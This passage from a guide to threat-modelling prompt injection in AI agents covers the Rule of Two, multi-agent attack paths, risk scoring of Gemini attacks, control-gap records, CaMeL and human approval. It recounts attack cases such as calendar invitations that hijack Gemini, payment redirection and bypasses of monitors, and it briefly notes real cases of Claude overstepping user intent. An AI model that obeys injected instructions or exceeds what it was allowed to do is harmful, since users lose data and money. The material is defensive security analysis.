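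The privilege rule flags the most agents, but its flags are not always useful. It flags the assistant that can only answer in plain text, where the worst result is a false answer, which may be acceptable if the user can check it. Meta's rule can miss agents that should be flagged. It allows the salary agent only because somebody decided that colleagues are trustworthy. If the analyst marked the colleagues' documents as untrusted, the agent would have all three properties.

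None of the rules flags the form-filling agent or the one without tools. Meta explicitly excludes misleading answers, which it considers a less serious consequence of injection.

### Sessions that change midway

An agent can also gain or lose abilities while it works, which Meta allows. In Meta's example, a session starts as [AC], with the agent browsing the internet. The system then turns off communication and gives the agent access to the company's internal systems. An attacker's text may still be in the context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

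Meta calls this a one-way switch. To see why it can't go back, let *a*ₜ be 1 if the agent has read any untrusted text by step *t*, let *b*ₜ be 1 if it has seen private data or can access a sensitive system, and let *c*ₜ be 1 if it can currently change state or communicate. Each is otherwise 0. The session follows the rule if

*a*ₜ*b*ₜ*c*ₜ = 0 at every step.

The developer can set *c*ₜ back to 0 by taking tools away. But *a*ₜ stays at 1 until the agent gets a fresh context, and so does *b*ₜ once private data has entered the context. If the system turned communication back on after the agent had read the internal files, the context would contain both the attacker's instructions and the private data, and the agent could send that data out.

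Even a fresh context doesn't help if it inherits something from the old one. Suppose that on Monday an agent can't send anything, but it reads a web page and the user's files and saves a note to its memory. On Tuesday it can send email, and it reads only the user's requests and its memory. The sessions look like [AB] and [BC], so both seem to follow the rule. But if Monday's note contains an instruction from the web page, Tuesday's session has all three properties. Unit 42's attack on the travel assistant also relied on a stored summary.

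The practitioner who annotated Meta's post wondered whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own state. They guessed that it doesn't, but thought it would need to for agents with persistent notes. If [C] did include such changes, Monday's session would break the rule when it saved the note. Alternatively, the system could store a trust label with the note, and Tuesday's session would count as having [A] as soon as it loaded the note.

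Some systems let only a little information through from untrusted text. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. A separate model with no access to files or the network reads each report, and ordinary code reduces its answer to one of three fixed words. The report's writer can therefore convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per report, which is too little for an instruction but enough to get a real bug dismissed. The protection disappears if the sorting agent opens the report itself. *Twin Agent* (2026) is less strict and lets an exploring agent send limited hints to a second agent that has the privileges. Longer hints are more useful to the second agent, but they also let an attacker convey more.

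### Teams that break the rule together

Text can carry an injection between agents as well as between sessions. For *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that paid a small firm's suppliers. The team ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to keep programs apart. One agent read suppliers' emails and could do nothing else. The other four could see private records and take actions, but could not open emails. Each agent followed the Rule of Two.

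Alhindi then checked the team as a whole. The check lists every agent that untrusted text could reach through messages or shared tools, and every agent that private data could reach. It flags any agent on both lists that can change state or send something out. It flagged all four agents that could do either.

To test this, Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address with a genuine invoice and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account seven times. The attacker received no money because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

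Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The experiment used one email and one older model, GPT-4o mini, so seven in 40 is not a general success rate. But the experiment shows that an attack can follow the path the check found, which a reviewer checking each agent separately would have missed.

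### What still needs a trace

The rules help people decide whether an agent needs a closer look and choose which ability to remove. Someone about to connect an email account to an agent that browses the web can apply the trifecta right away. A flag doesn't mean that an attack is likely to work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which of the agent's actions to allow. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded, and an Anthropic employee said the company should have titled the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent evidence and doubted that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that a project's instructions presented as a normal step. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%.

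The rules help less with an agent that needs a dangerous ability to do its job, because they don't cover how the agent uses it. In another experiment, Alhindi ran banking and workplace-chat tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and had the kernel block every function that the user's task didn't require. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%. All the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task required, and about half of them used the payment function to send money to the attacker. The agent needs the same ability to pay a bill as to pay an attacker, so the analyst still has to trace who could choose the recipient.

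A rule also can't reveal an ability that the reviewer doesn't know about. A reviewer could have mistaken Cline's issue-sorting agent for the kind of sandboxed [AC] agent that Ayzenberg described. The reviewer would have had to trace the agent's commands as far as the shared cache to learn that [B] also applied.

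## Ranking the consequences

The trace produces a list of harmful outcomes, and a team can rarely deal with them all at once. For an agent that reads email, searches company files and pays invoices, the list might include stolen personnel files, a redirected payment and a wiped calendar. The third step of the method ranks these outcomes so that the team knows where to start and which ones it might accept.

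### What makes one outcome worse than another

Consequences are hard to rank by the size of the loss because losses come in different units, such as money, private records, hours of work and injuries. A general-purpose score can hide the difference. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, a 2026 paper on a clinical assistant, uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software flaws. Altering a patient's diagnosis or treatment gets the same impact score as disclosing data, 3.60, because CVSS rates the damage to the data's integrity or confidentiality, not what happens to the patient.

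Whether harm can be undone can matter more than how large it is. A company can restore a calendar from a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a payment, but nobody can take back personnel files that a stranger has read. *SIEVE* (2025), a defence that decides which tool calls to approve, gives each tool a fixed risk score between 0 and 1. Irreversible, externally visible or costly operations score higher, and read-only ones generally score lower. Fixed scores are quick to use, but they don't reflect how the agent uses the tool. For example, the calendar assistant's web tool was read-only but could still leak every appointment irreversibly.

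The number of people affected matters because an attacker can send the same email to every customer. How quickly someone notices the harm matters because people can limit it only if they notice in time. The malicious version of Cline was available for about eight hours, and an earlier alarm would have meant fewer downloads. Noticing quickly can also determine whether the harm can be undone, since a deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is recoverable only if someone misses it before then.

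The attacker's effort doesn't change how bad an outcome is, but if two outcomes are equally bad, the team should fix the one that takes a single email before the one that takes a stolen password.

### A scoring scheme from car security

Carmakers have a standard for this kind of ranking, ISO/SAE 21434, released in August 2021. It calls for rating the impact of each threat and the feasibility of each attack, but doesn't define exactly what the ratings mean (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*). Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the standard to AI assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!* and supplied their own definitions.

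They rate the impact on the user in four categories:

| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | No loss | Under $100 | Under $1,000 | Under $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| Operational | No effect | Easy to reverse | Takes some effort to reverse | Takes significant effort to reverse | Lost capability, such as a stolen account |
| Safety | No effect | Slight distress, such as from false information | Significant distress, or a slight physical effect | A physical effect that could lead to worse, such as an open window | A threat to life |
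| Privacy | No effect | Leak of non-sensitive data | The user's approximate location | Leak of important data, such as calendar events | Leak of emails or passwords, or live video of the user |

The overall impact is the highest of the four ratings. An average would make a threat to life look less serious just because it cost no money.

For likelihood, they score six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks:

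| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | A server with a graphics processor (GPU) | A cluster of GPUs | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | A layperson | A computing graduate | Someone with a PhD in AI | Several experts |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often, such as at certain hours | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works internally |
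| Preparation | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User's part | None | A common request, such as asking for the next meetings | A rarer request | Extensive, such as typing in personal details |

The average of the six scores gives the likelihood. Below 0.6 the attack is very unlikely, from 0.6 it is unlikely, from 1.2 moderately likely, from 1.8 likely, and from 2.4 very likely. A matrix then combines likelihood with impact:

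| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

In one attack, a calendar invitation makes Google's Gemini open the smart windows in the user's home. Nassi and colleagues rate the financial impact as negligible and the operational impact as minor, because the user can close the windows. They rate the safety impact as severe because a burglar could climb in. They rate the privacy impact as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and this makes the overall rating critical.

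The attack scores 3 for equipment, window of opportunity, knowledge and preparation, and 2 for expertise and the user's part. The likelihood is

(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 16/6 ≈ 2.67,

which is "very likely", and with a critical impact the risk is critical. By the scheme's own definitions, knowledge should score 2, because the attacker needs the user's email address. That would lower the average to 2.5, which is still very likely.

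### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues studied three assistants: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared file. The instructions took effect when the user asked about their meetings, emails or files, though in many attacks the assistant waited for the user's next reply before acting.

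The 14 scenarios fall into five classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects one conversation. The scenarios are abusive messages, spam and phishing.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** affects later conversations too. The scenario is disinformation.
- **Tool misuse** turns a tool of the agent that read the injection against the user. The scenario is deleting or adding calendar events.
- **Automatic agent invocation** gets a different agent to act. The scenarios are opening windows, turning on a boiler and switching lights.
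- **Automatic app invocation** opens other apps on an Android phone. The scenarios are downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user over Zoom, stealing meeting details, stealing emails, and a worm that sends itself to the user's contacts.

The researchers ran their tests on their own accounts, but for disinformation they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they inferred the worm scenario from the email theft. The table shows their ratings before and after a set of proposed safeguards.

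| Risk before | Scenarios | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the table above has ten out of 14, or 71%. Counting video streaming twice, once for each of the two assistants it affected, gives 11 out of 15, which matches the 73%. The rating for disinformation is also inconsistent. The researchers describe its safety impact as minor, which would make it a medium risk in the matrix, but their summary table lists the impact as negligible. Neither inconsistency changes the overall finding that most of the threats pose a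 high to critical risk.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google called the scenarios theoretical but made fixing them a priority. Before the paper came out that August, Google had added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. It also reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that its defences held.

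### Where the lower ratings came from

The "after" ratings don't come from a new round of attacks. Nassi and colleagues imagined an assistant with five safeguards of their own design, such as keeping each agent's context separate, and estimated what an attacker would need to get past them. They left the impact ratings alone and lowered four of the six likelihood scores. The attacker would now need a GPU cluster (1), a PhD in AI (1), detailed knowledge of the safeguards (0) and several months (0). The window of opportunity stayed at 3 and the user's part at 2, so the average became

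(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17.

This is just within the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2. If the attacker needed three weeks instead of several months, the preparation score would rise to 1 and the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely". The four worst threats would then go from medium to high, so whether a company accepts the risk could depend on one uncertain guess.

All five classes of attack got the same six scores, even though all five safeguards apply to the attacks that open other apps and only one applies to deleting calendar events.

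Later attacks on Gemini suggest that such estimates can be optimistic. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a researcher at the company, where Yair also works, tested Gemini again after Google's changes. The original technique for delaying an action failed every time. By trial and error, the researcher got around the new defence using message notifications and reproduced almost all of the earlier outcomes. SafeBreach told Google on 17 August 2025, less than six months after the first report, and Google confirmed a fix that November. Android Authority reported that another security company, Miggo, had also got past Gemini's defences with a calendar invitation, and that Google had again added protections.

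SafeBreach attacked Google's safeguards rather than the ones the researchers had scored, so its success doesn't directly refute their ratings. But suppose a reviewer scored the new attack in the defender's favour, giving it 1 for expertise and 0 for preparation. If the attacker needed only ordinary equipment and the victim's contact details, the average would be 11/6, or about 1.83. That score would rate the attack as "likely" and make the risk of a video-streaming attack very high.

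### What an average can hide

None of the six factors measures how often the model follows the injected instructions. An attack that works every time gets the same score as one that works once in a thousand attempts, as long as both take the same equipment, skill and preparation. This suits a method that assumes the injection succeeds, and it means the scores don't go out of date with every new model. But the scheme measures how easy an attack is to attempt, so "very likely" is a misleading label. The car standard's term, "attack feasibility", is more accurate.

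Averaging also lets five easy factors outweigh one decisive obstacle. Suppose an attack requires secret details of how the assistant works (scored 0) but is as easy as possible on the other five factors (scored 3 each). The average is 15/6 = 2.5, so the scheme rates the attack as very likely even if no outsider can get those details.

Other schemes that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe give a single obstacle more weight. EVITA, a European car-security project, adds up points for difficulty. The need for secret knowledge adds 11 points, which alone moves an attack from the easiest of five levels to the second easiest. More than six months' preparation adds 19, which alone moves it to the third easiest. CVSS multiplies its factors. If an attack requires high privileges rather than none, that factor falls from 0.85 to 0.27, and the whole score drops by about two thirds.

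EVITA also has a rule for attacks with several steps, which suits the attack paths from the trace. If every step is necessary, the path is only as feasible as its hardest step. If several paths lead to the same outcome, the easiest one counts:

feasibility(outcome) = max over paths ( min over steps ( feasibility(step) ) ).

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) similarly scores each of an attacker's goals by the most plausible path. This rule can overrate a long path because it treats the steps like a single step. Five independent steps that each work half the time succeed together only about 3% of the time.

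The Gemini scores leave out some obstacles. Google Calendar users can choose to add invitations automatically only from people they know, which would keep out a stranger's invitation. Nassi and colleagues reply that most users probably keep the default setting, and that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse or a boss. Both points are reasonable, but they make the likelihood depend on who the attacker is, which a single score can't show.

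The impact scale has gaps too. It covers harm to only one user, so a worm that spreads through thousands of inboxes gets the same rating as the theft of one person's emails. Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking more people takes almost no extra effort, but their scores don't reflect this. EVITA raises the severity when an attack affects several vehicles. It also rates whether the driver could still avoid an accident. A similar rating for whether an agent's user could still prevent the harm would be useful, since a user can stop a payment during a countdown but has no such chance with a leak through a background web request.

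### Consequence alone, or consequence times likelihood

Unit 42's researchers collected injections from real websites and rated each only by the harm it would do if it succeeded, because they had little information about which techniques work. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, which they rated low. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, which they rated critical.

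Google found similar destructive commands when it searched a public archive of web pages, but considered them unlikely to succeed. Most looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. A company that ranked threats by severity alone might still address these commands first.

Unit 42's ratings also depend on what the attacker asks for rather than what the agent can do. Unit 42 rates a hidden instruction to delete a database as critical, but one to send $5,000 to the attacker as only high. For a shopping agent with a wallet and no database, the payment should rank above the deletion. The trace avoids this mistake because it lists only outcomes that the agent in question can cause.

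Ranking by consequence alone can also make a team overlook small losses that add up. Suppose an online shop's agent can wrongly issue a £20 refund or leak the customer database, which would cost the shop £3 million. If the agent issues 2,000 wrongful refunds a year, they cost £40,000. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, its expected cost is

0.01 × £3,000,000 = £30,000,

so the refunds come first. But if the true chance is 10%, the expected cost of a leak is £300,000 and the order reverses. The shop can count its refunds, but it has no good way to tell a 1% chance of a leak from a 10% chance, especially if it changes models twice a year. Even a correct expected cost would be an incomplete guide for a shop that could absorb £40,000 a year but would go bankrupt after a £3 million loss.

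Past incidents don't settle the likelihood either. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that OWASP, a non-profit that lists common security risks, still ranked prompt injection first for applications built on language models. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in the previous November, but its search covered few social media pages and no private email, so it can't show how often attackers email a particular company. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting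 that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, so a company that had rated the threat as unlikely in spring would have had to revise its list by autumn.

It makes sense to rank small, frequent losses that a company can count and afford by multiplying their severity by their likelihood. Losses that it could neither reverse nor survive should be ranked by severity first, then by the effort required of the attacker when outcomes are about equally bad.

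### When everything is critical

A common complaint about worst-case thinking is that it makes everything critical. If analysts assume that every attack works, every agent with an inbox ranks at the top, and the ranking no longer helps anyone set priorities.

Adding a likelihood score doesn't necessarily help rank the consequences. In the Gemini study, 13 of the 14 scenarios had the same likelihood, "very likely", so the impact ratings determined almost the whole order. The exception was phishing, which dropped from critical to very high because the user has to type in personal details. In the "after" ratings, all 14 had the same likelihood, and the main change was that every label became milder.

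The complaint is partly based on a misunderstanding. The method assumes that the attacker controls the model, not that every safeguard fails, so a spending limit in ordinary code still caps the loss. If all of a team's agents are ranked critical, the agents may have too much access.

Coarse labels also obscure differences in severity. On the Gemini scale, losses of $11,000 and $11 million are both critical. A team can distinguish them by recording the amounts, the number of people affected and the recovery time. "Leaks 400 employees' bank details, permanently" and "stops the booking system for two hours" might both get the top label, but most people would readily choose to fix the leak first.

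Ranking by consequence doesn't help with a very powerful agent, for which every input leads to the same worst outcome. If an email, a web page and a shared file can each cause a coding agent to wipe the same server, the only difference is how easily an attacker can write to each one. The inventory already records this, so the team can rank the three paths by the attacker's effort. But blocking the easiest path would leave the other two open, while a safeguard on the server would protect against all three.

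## Turning consequences into a list of control gaps

Existing safeguards may rule out some consequences on the ranked list. An attacker could tell a payment agent to empty the company's account, for example, but the bank may refuse any transfer above £500. In the fourth step, the team takes each consequence, starting with the worst, and checks whether an existing safeguard would stop it. If none would, the team records a control gap.

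### The record for each gap

A useful record has nine fields:

| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Input | The channel that the attacker writes to, and who can write to it |
| Attack path | The steps from that input to the harm |
| Worst consequence | The most harmful outcome that the agent's tools and permissions allow |
| Existing control | Every safeguard now on the path |
| Does it hold if the model obeys the attacker? | Yes, no or partly, with the reason |
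| Remaining loss | How much harm is still possible, counting only the controls that hold |
| Fix | The change that would reduce the remaining loss |
| Owner | The person who has to make the change or accept the loss |
| Test | Something the team can try that would show the fix isn't working |

The fifth field is the main difference from an ordinary list of risks, where any installed safeguard tends to count. Suppose the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, tells an agent never to refund more than £200. That instruction is only text in the context, like the attacker's, so if the model obeys the attacker, the remaining loss is the same as it would be without the instruction.

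If the payment service itself rejects refunds above £200, a hijacked model that requests £5,000 will get an error message, because the model's output does not determine what the service allows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls such limits deterministic controls and recommends placing them "outside the agent's reasoning loop". The instruction in the system prompt is still worth keeping, because it may prevent honest mistakes and make some attacks fail.

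Some controls look deterministic but depend on the model. A refund tool might require a manager's approval but let the model fill in the field that records it. The code checks the field every time, but a hijacked model can write "yes". An analyst should therefore find out where each value in a check comes from.

A permission can also fail because the system checks it too rarely. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent that relies on access decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request, and can then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

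### Where a control can cut the attack path

Controls can act at different points between the attacker's text and the harm. The table lists them roughly in the order an attack would meet them.

| Kind of control | Example | Does it hold if the model obeys the attacker? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the input | A coding agent never sees issues from unknown accounts | Yes, for that input | The agent can't help those people |
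| Withhold data or privileges | An email agent has no access to personnel files | Yes | The agent can't do tasks that need them |
| Limit the tool or its arguments | Refunds go only to the card that paid | Yes, if code supplies or checks the value | Unusual but legitimate requests fail |
| Separate reading from acting | One model reads an invoice, and another plans the payment without seeing it | Yes against added actions, but the invoice may still contain false values | More development work and less flexibility |
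| Require approval | A person confirms each payment | Only if the person notices the problem | Time and attention |
| Detect | An alert goes off after 20 refunds in an hour | Partly, because some harm happens first | False alarms |
| Undo | Staff restore a deleted record | Yes, if the harm is reversible | Backups, and sometimes a delay before changes take effect |

An early control protects against everything one input could cause, while a late control protects a particular asset from every input. Rules such as the Rule of Two help a team choose which broad ability to remove, but most useful agents need several kinds of control.

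Withholding access doesn't have to be permanent. The Frontier Model Forum mentions systems that let a user grant access to sensitive information for a single task, and a "logged out" mode in which an agent browses without the user's credentials. A hijacked browser agent in that mode can still open a shop's website, but it can't order anything from the user's account.

### Safe Url

OpenAI calls the check described earlier Safe Url. It lets an agent open a web address automatically only if a crawler has already found that address in public, so it limits one argument of one kind of action. The check also covers browsing in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and searches in its Deep Research tool.

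Safe Url also prevents the agent from silently opening legitimate addresses that the crawler hasn't seen, such as a new page or a private link to a shared document. OpenAI rejected a short list of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through them. Safe Url should produce fewer warnings, but it still relies on the user's judgment when one appears. It also doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

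The researcher who writes Embrace The Red reported the underlying leak in early 2023. OpenAI added a first version of the check that December, but the researcher found ways around it and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after the initial report. The researcher calls the current design a significant improvement but warns that every development team at OpenAI has to adopt it. A gap record should therefore name the products and tools that a control covers, because an attacker needs only one uncovered product or tool.

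### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

When an agent has to read strangers' text and also take actions, separate parts of it can sometimes do the two jobs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

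| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any tool returns untrusted data | An attacker can still change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can still cause a false answer about their own document |
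| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles the results as placeholders it can't look inside | An attacker can still choose the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | An attacker can still change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The first step still reads the request |

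Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under the second pattern, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. A malicious invitation can't add a recipient or tool call, but it can change what the email says. The worst consequence is then that the boss receives a false message, where before it was anything the assistant can do. The record should list this smaller consequence instead of marking the gap as closed.

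All six patterns make an agent less general. For example, a coding agent looking for a bug has to read one error message before it can decide which file to open next, so it can't plan every step in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff and doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a working version of the fifth pattern. It handles a request in four steps:

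1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Special software, called an interpreter, runs the program. If the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the record.
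4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against security policies. For example, a policy might block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read it.

The first two steps prevent an attacker from adding a tool call, and the last two address manipulated arguments. If a program pays an electricity bill, the bill can't add a second payment, but it could still contain a false account number. A policy that accepts account numbers only from the user's saved payees would catch this.

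*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's effect on usefulness by running five models on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates to four specialists. Running every agent under CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any output, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

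On a set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL with no security policies, so their results measure how well it prevents added actions but not how well it protects arguments.

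Every attack that still succeeded exploited a weakness in how one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a team of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their programs. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The notification agent wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

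Giving agents separate channels for instructions and data fixed this. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version, but its usefulness fell by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The Frontier Model Forum's statement that a system with CaMeL can always trace each piece of data to its source is therefore safe to rely on only within a single agent.

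CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because it writes longer programs.

A newer approach lets the agent work normally and checks each tool call just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the permitted effects from the user's request, which injected text can't alter. In tests against other defences on eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. In a small adaptive test, none of 30 attacks achieved an effect outside the user's request. However, the tested version can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked, so the full formal guarantee doesn't apply to it. The guarantees also cover only the effects that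 developers have described for each tool.

### What human approval catches

Teams turn to approval most readily because it needs only a button, but whether it works depends on what the approver can see. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so an approver who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

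*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to test four approval screens. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
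| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

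People are much worse at catching dangerous requests when those requests are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent in a test environment. In each session, the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

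Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But real users may not be much more careful, since they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. By contrast, they reject 39% of its proposed plans. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that agents should ask users fewer questions and ask about larger decisions.

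The Frontier Model Forum warns that approval that users click through can create an "illusion of oversight". Approval should therefore count as "partly" at best in the fifth field of a gap record, and only if ordinary code decides when to ask, writes the description and carries out exactly what the person approved. A hijacked agent would presumably decide that it never needs approval, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise tells designers and operators not to leave that decision to the agent.

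### Detecting and undoing

An automatic check can block an action or alert someone after it has happened. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the agent's next action with the user's restrictions. When they let it block actions, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The two models completed 104 and 110 of 120 legitimate runs without the monitor, and each completed four fewer with it. But when some activity records were missing, only 76.7% of legitimate runs were completed, because the monitor also blocked actions it couldn't check.

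Claude Code's classifier is itself a language model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text on a malicious page can't address it directly. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Claude Code stops a session after three blocked actions in a row. If three attempts to send data out were independent, at least one would get through about 16% of the time:

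1 − (1 − 0.057)³ ≈ 0.16.

An alert after the event limits how long the harm continues. If fraudulent refunds cost £10,000 an hour and someone stops the agent within 15 minutes, the loss is about £2,500. The same alert is nearly useless against a data leak completed in a single email.

Undoing an agent's actions works best when the team has prepared for it, for example by keeping the old version of every record the agent can change. It also requires a reliable account of what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

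### A support agent, worked to the end

The following example and its figures are hypothetical. An online shop with 200,000 customers has an agent that answers support tickets. The agent can search all orders, email any address, refund up to £200 and change the details on any customer's account. The shop's code enforces the £200 limit and allows one refund and one account change per ticket. The only other restrictions are in the system prompt, which tells the agent to refund only genuine claims, keep customers' data private and ask for an order number before changing an account.

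The agent handles 50 tickets an hour, and nobody watches it between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. If an attacker fills the queue all night and every ticket produces the largest refund, the shop loses

50 × 12 × £200 = £120,000.

The shop changes its payment code to cap refunds at £2,000 a day. If the cap resets at midnight, an overnight attack could take £2,000 before midnight and another £2,000 after it, so the code should count refunds over the previous 24 hours. This limits the loss to £2,000 a day, and an alert when the agent reaches the cap keeps the attack from continuing unnoticed for a week. However, an attacker can use up the cap with ten tickets and leave genuine customers waiting until staff arrive.

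Requiring approval instead would leave staff with 600 refunds to check in the morning, which would take five and a half hours at 33 seconds each. If they approved 24% of the fraudulent refunds, as people did with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the shop would lose about £29,000. If they approved 86%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it would lose about £104,000. These are only rough comparisons because neither study was about refunds. The cap limits the loss to £2,000 a day even if nobody notices the fraud.

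A numerical limit is less useful for protecting customer data, because the shop can absorb a £2,000 loss but can't retrieve names and addresses once an attacker has them. If each search returns up to 100 orders and the agent can run 20 searches per ticket, an attacker could get 2,000 orders from a single hostile ticket and all the shop's orders from a night's tickets. Even if the shop allowed only one search per ticket, with five results, the attacker could collect 3,000 people's names and addresses a night.

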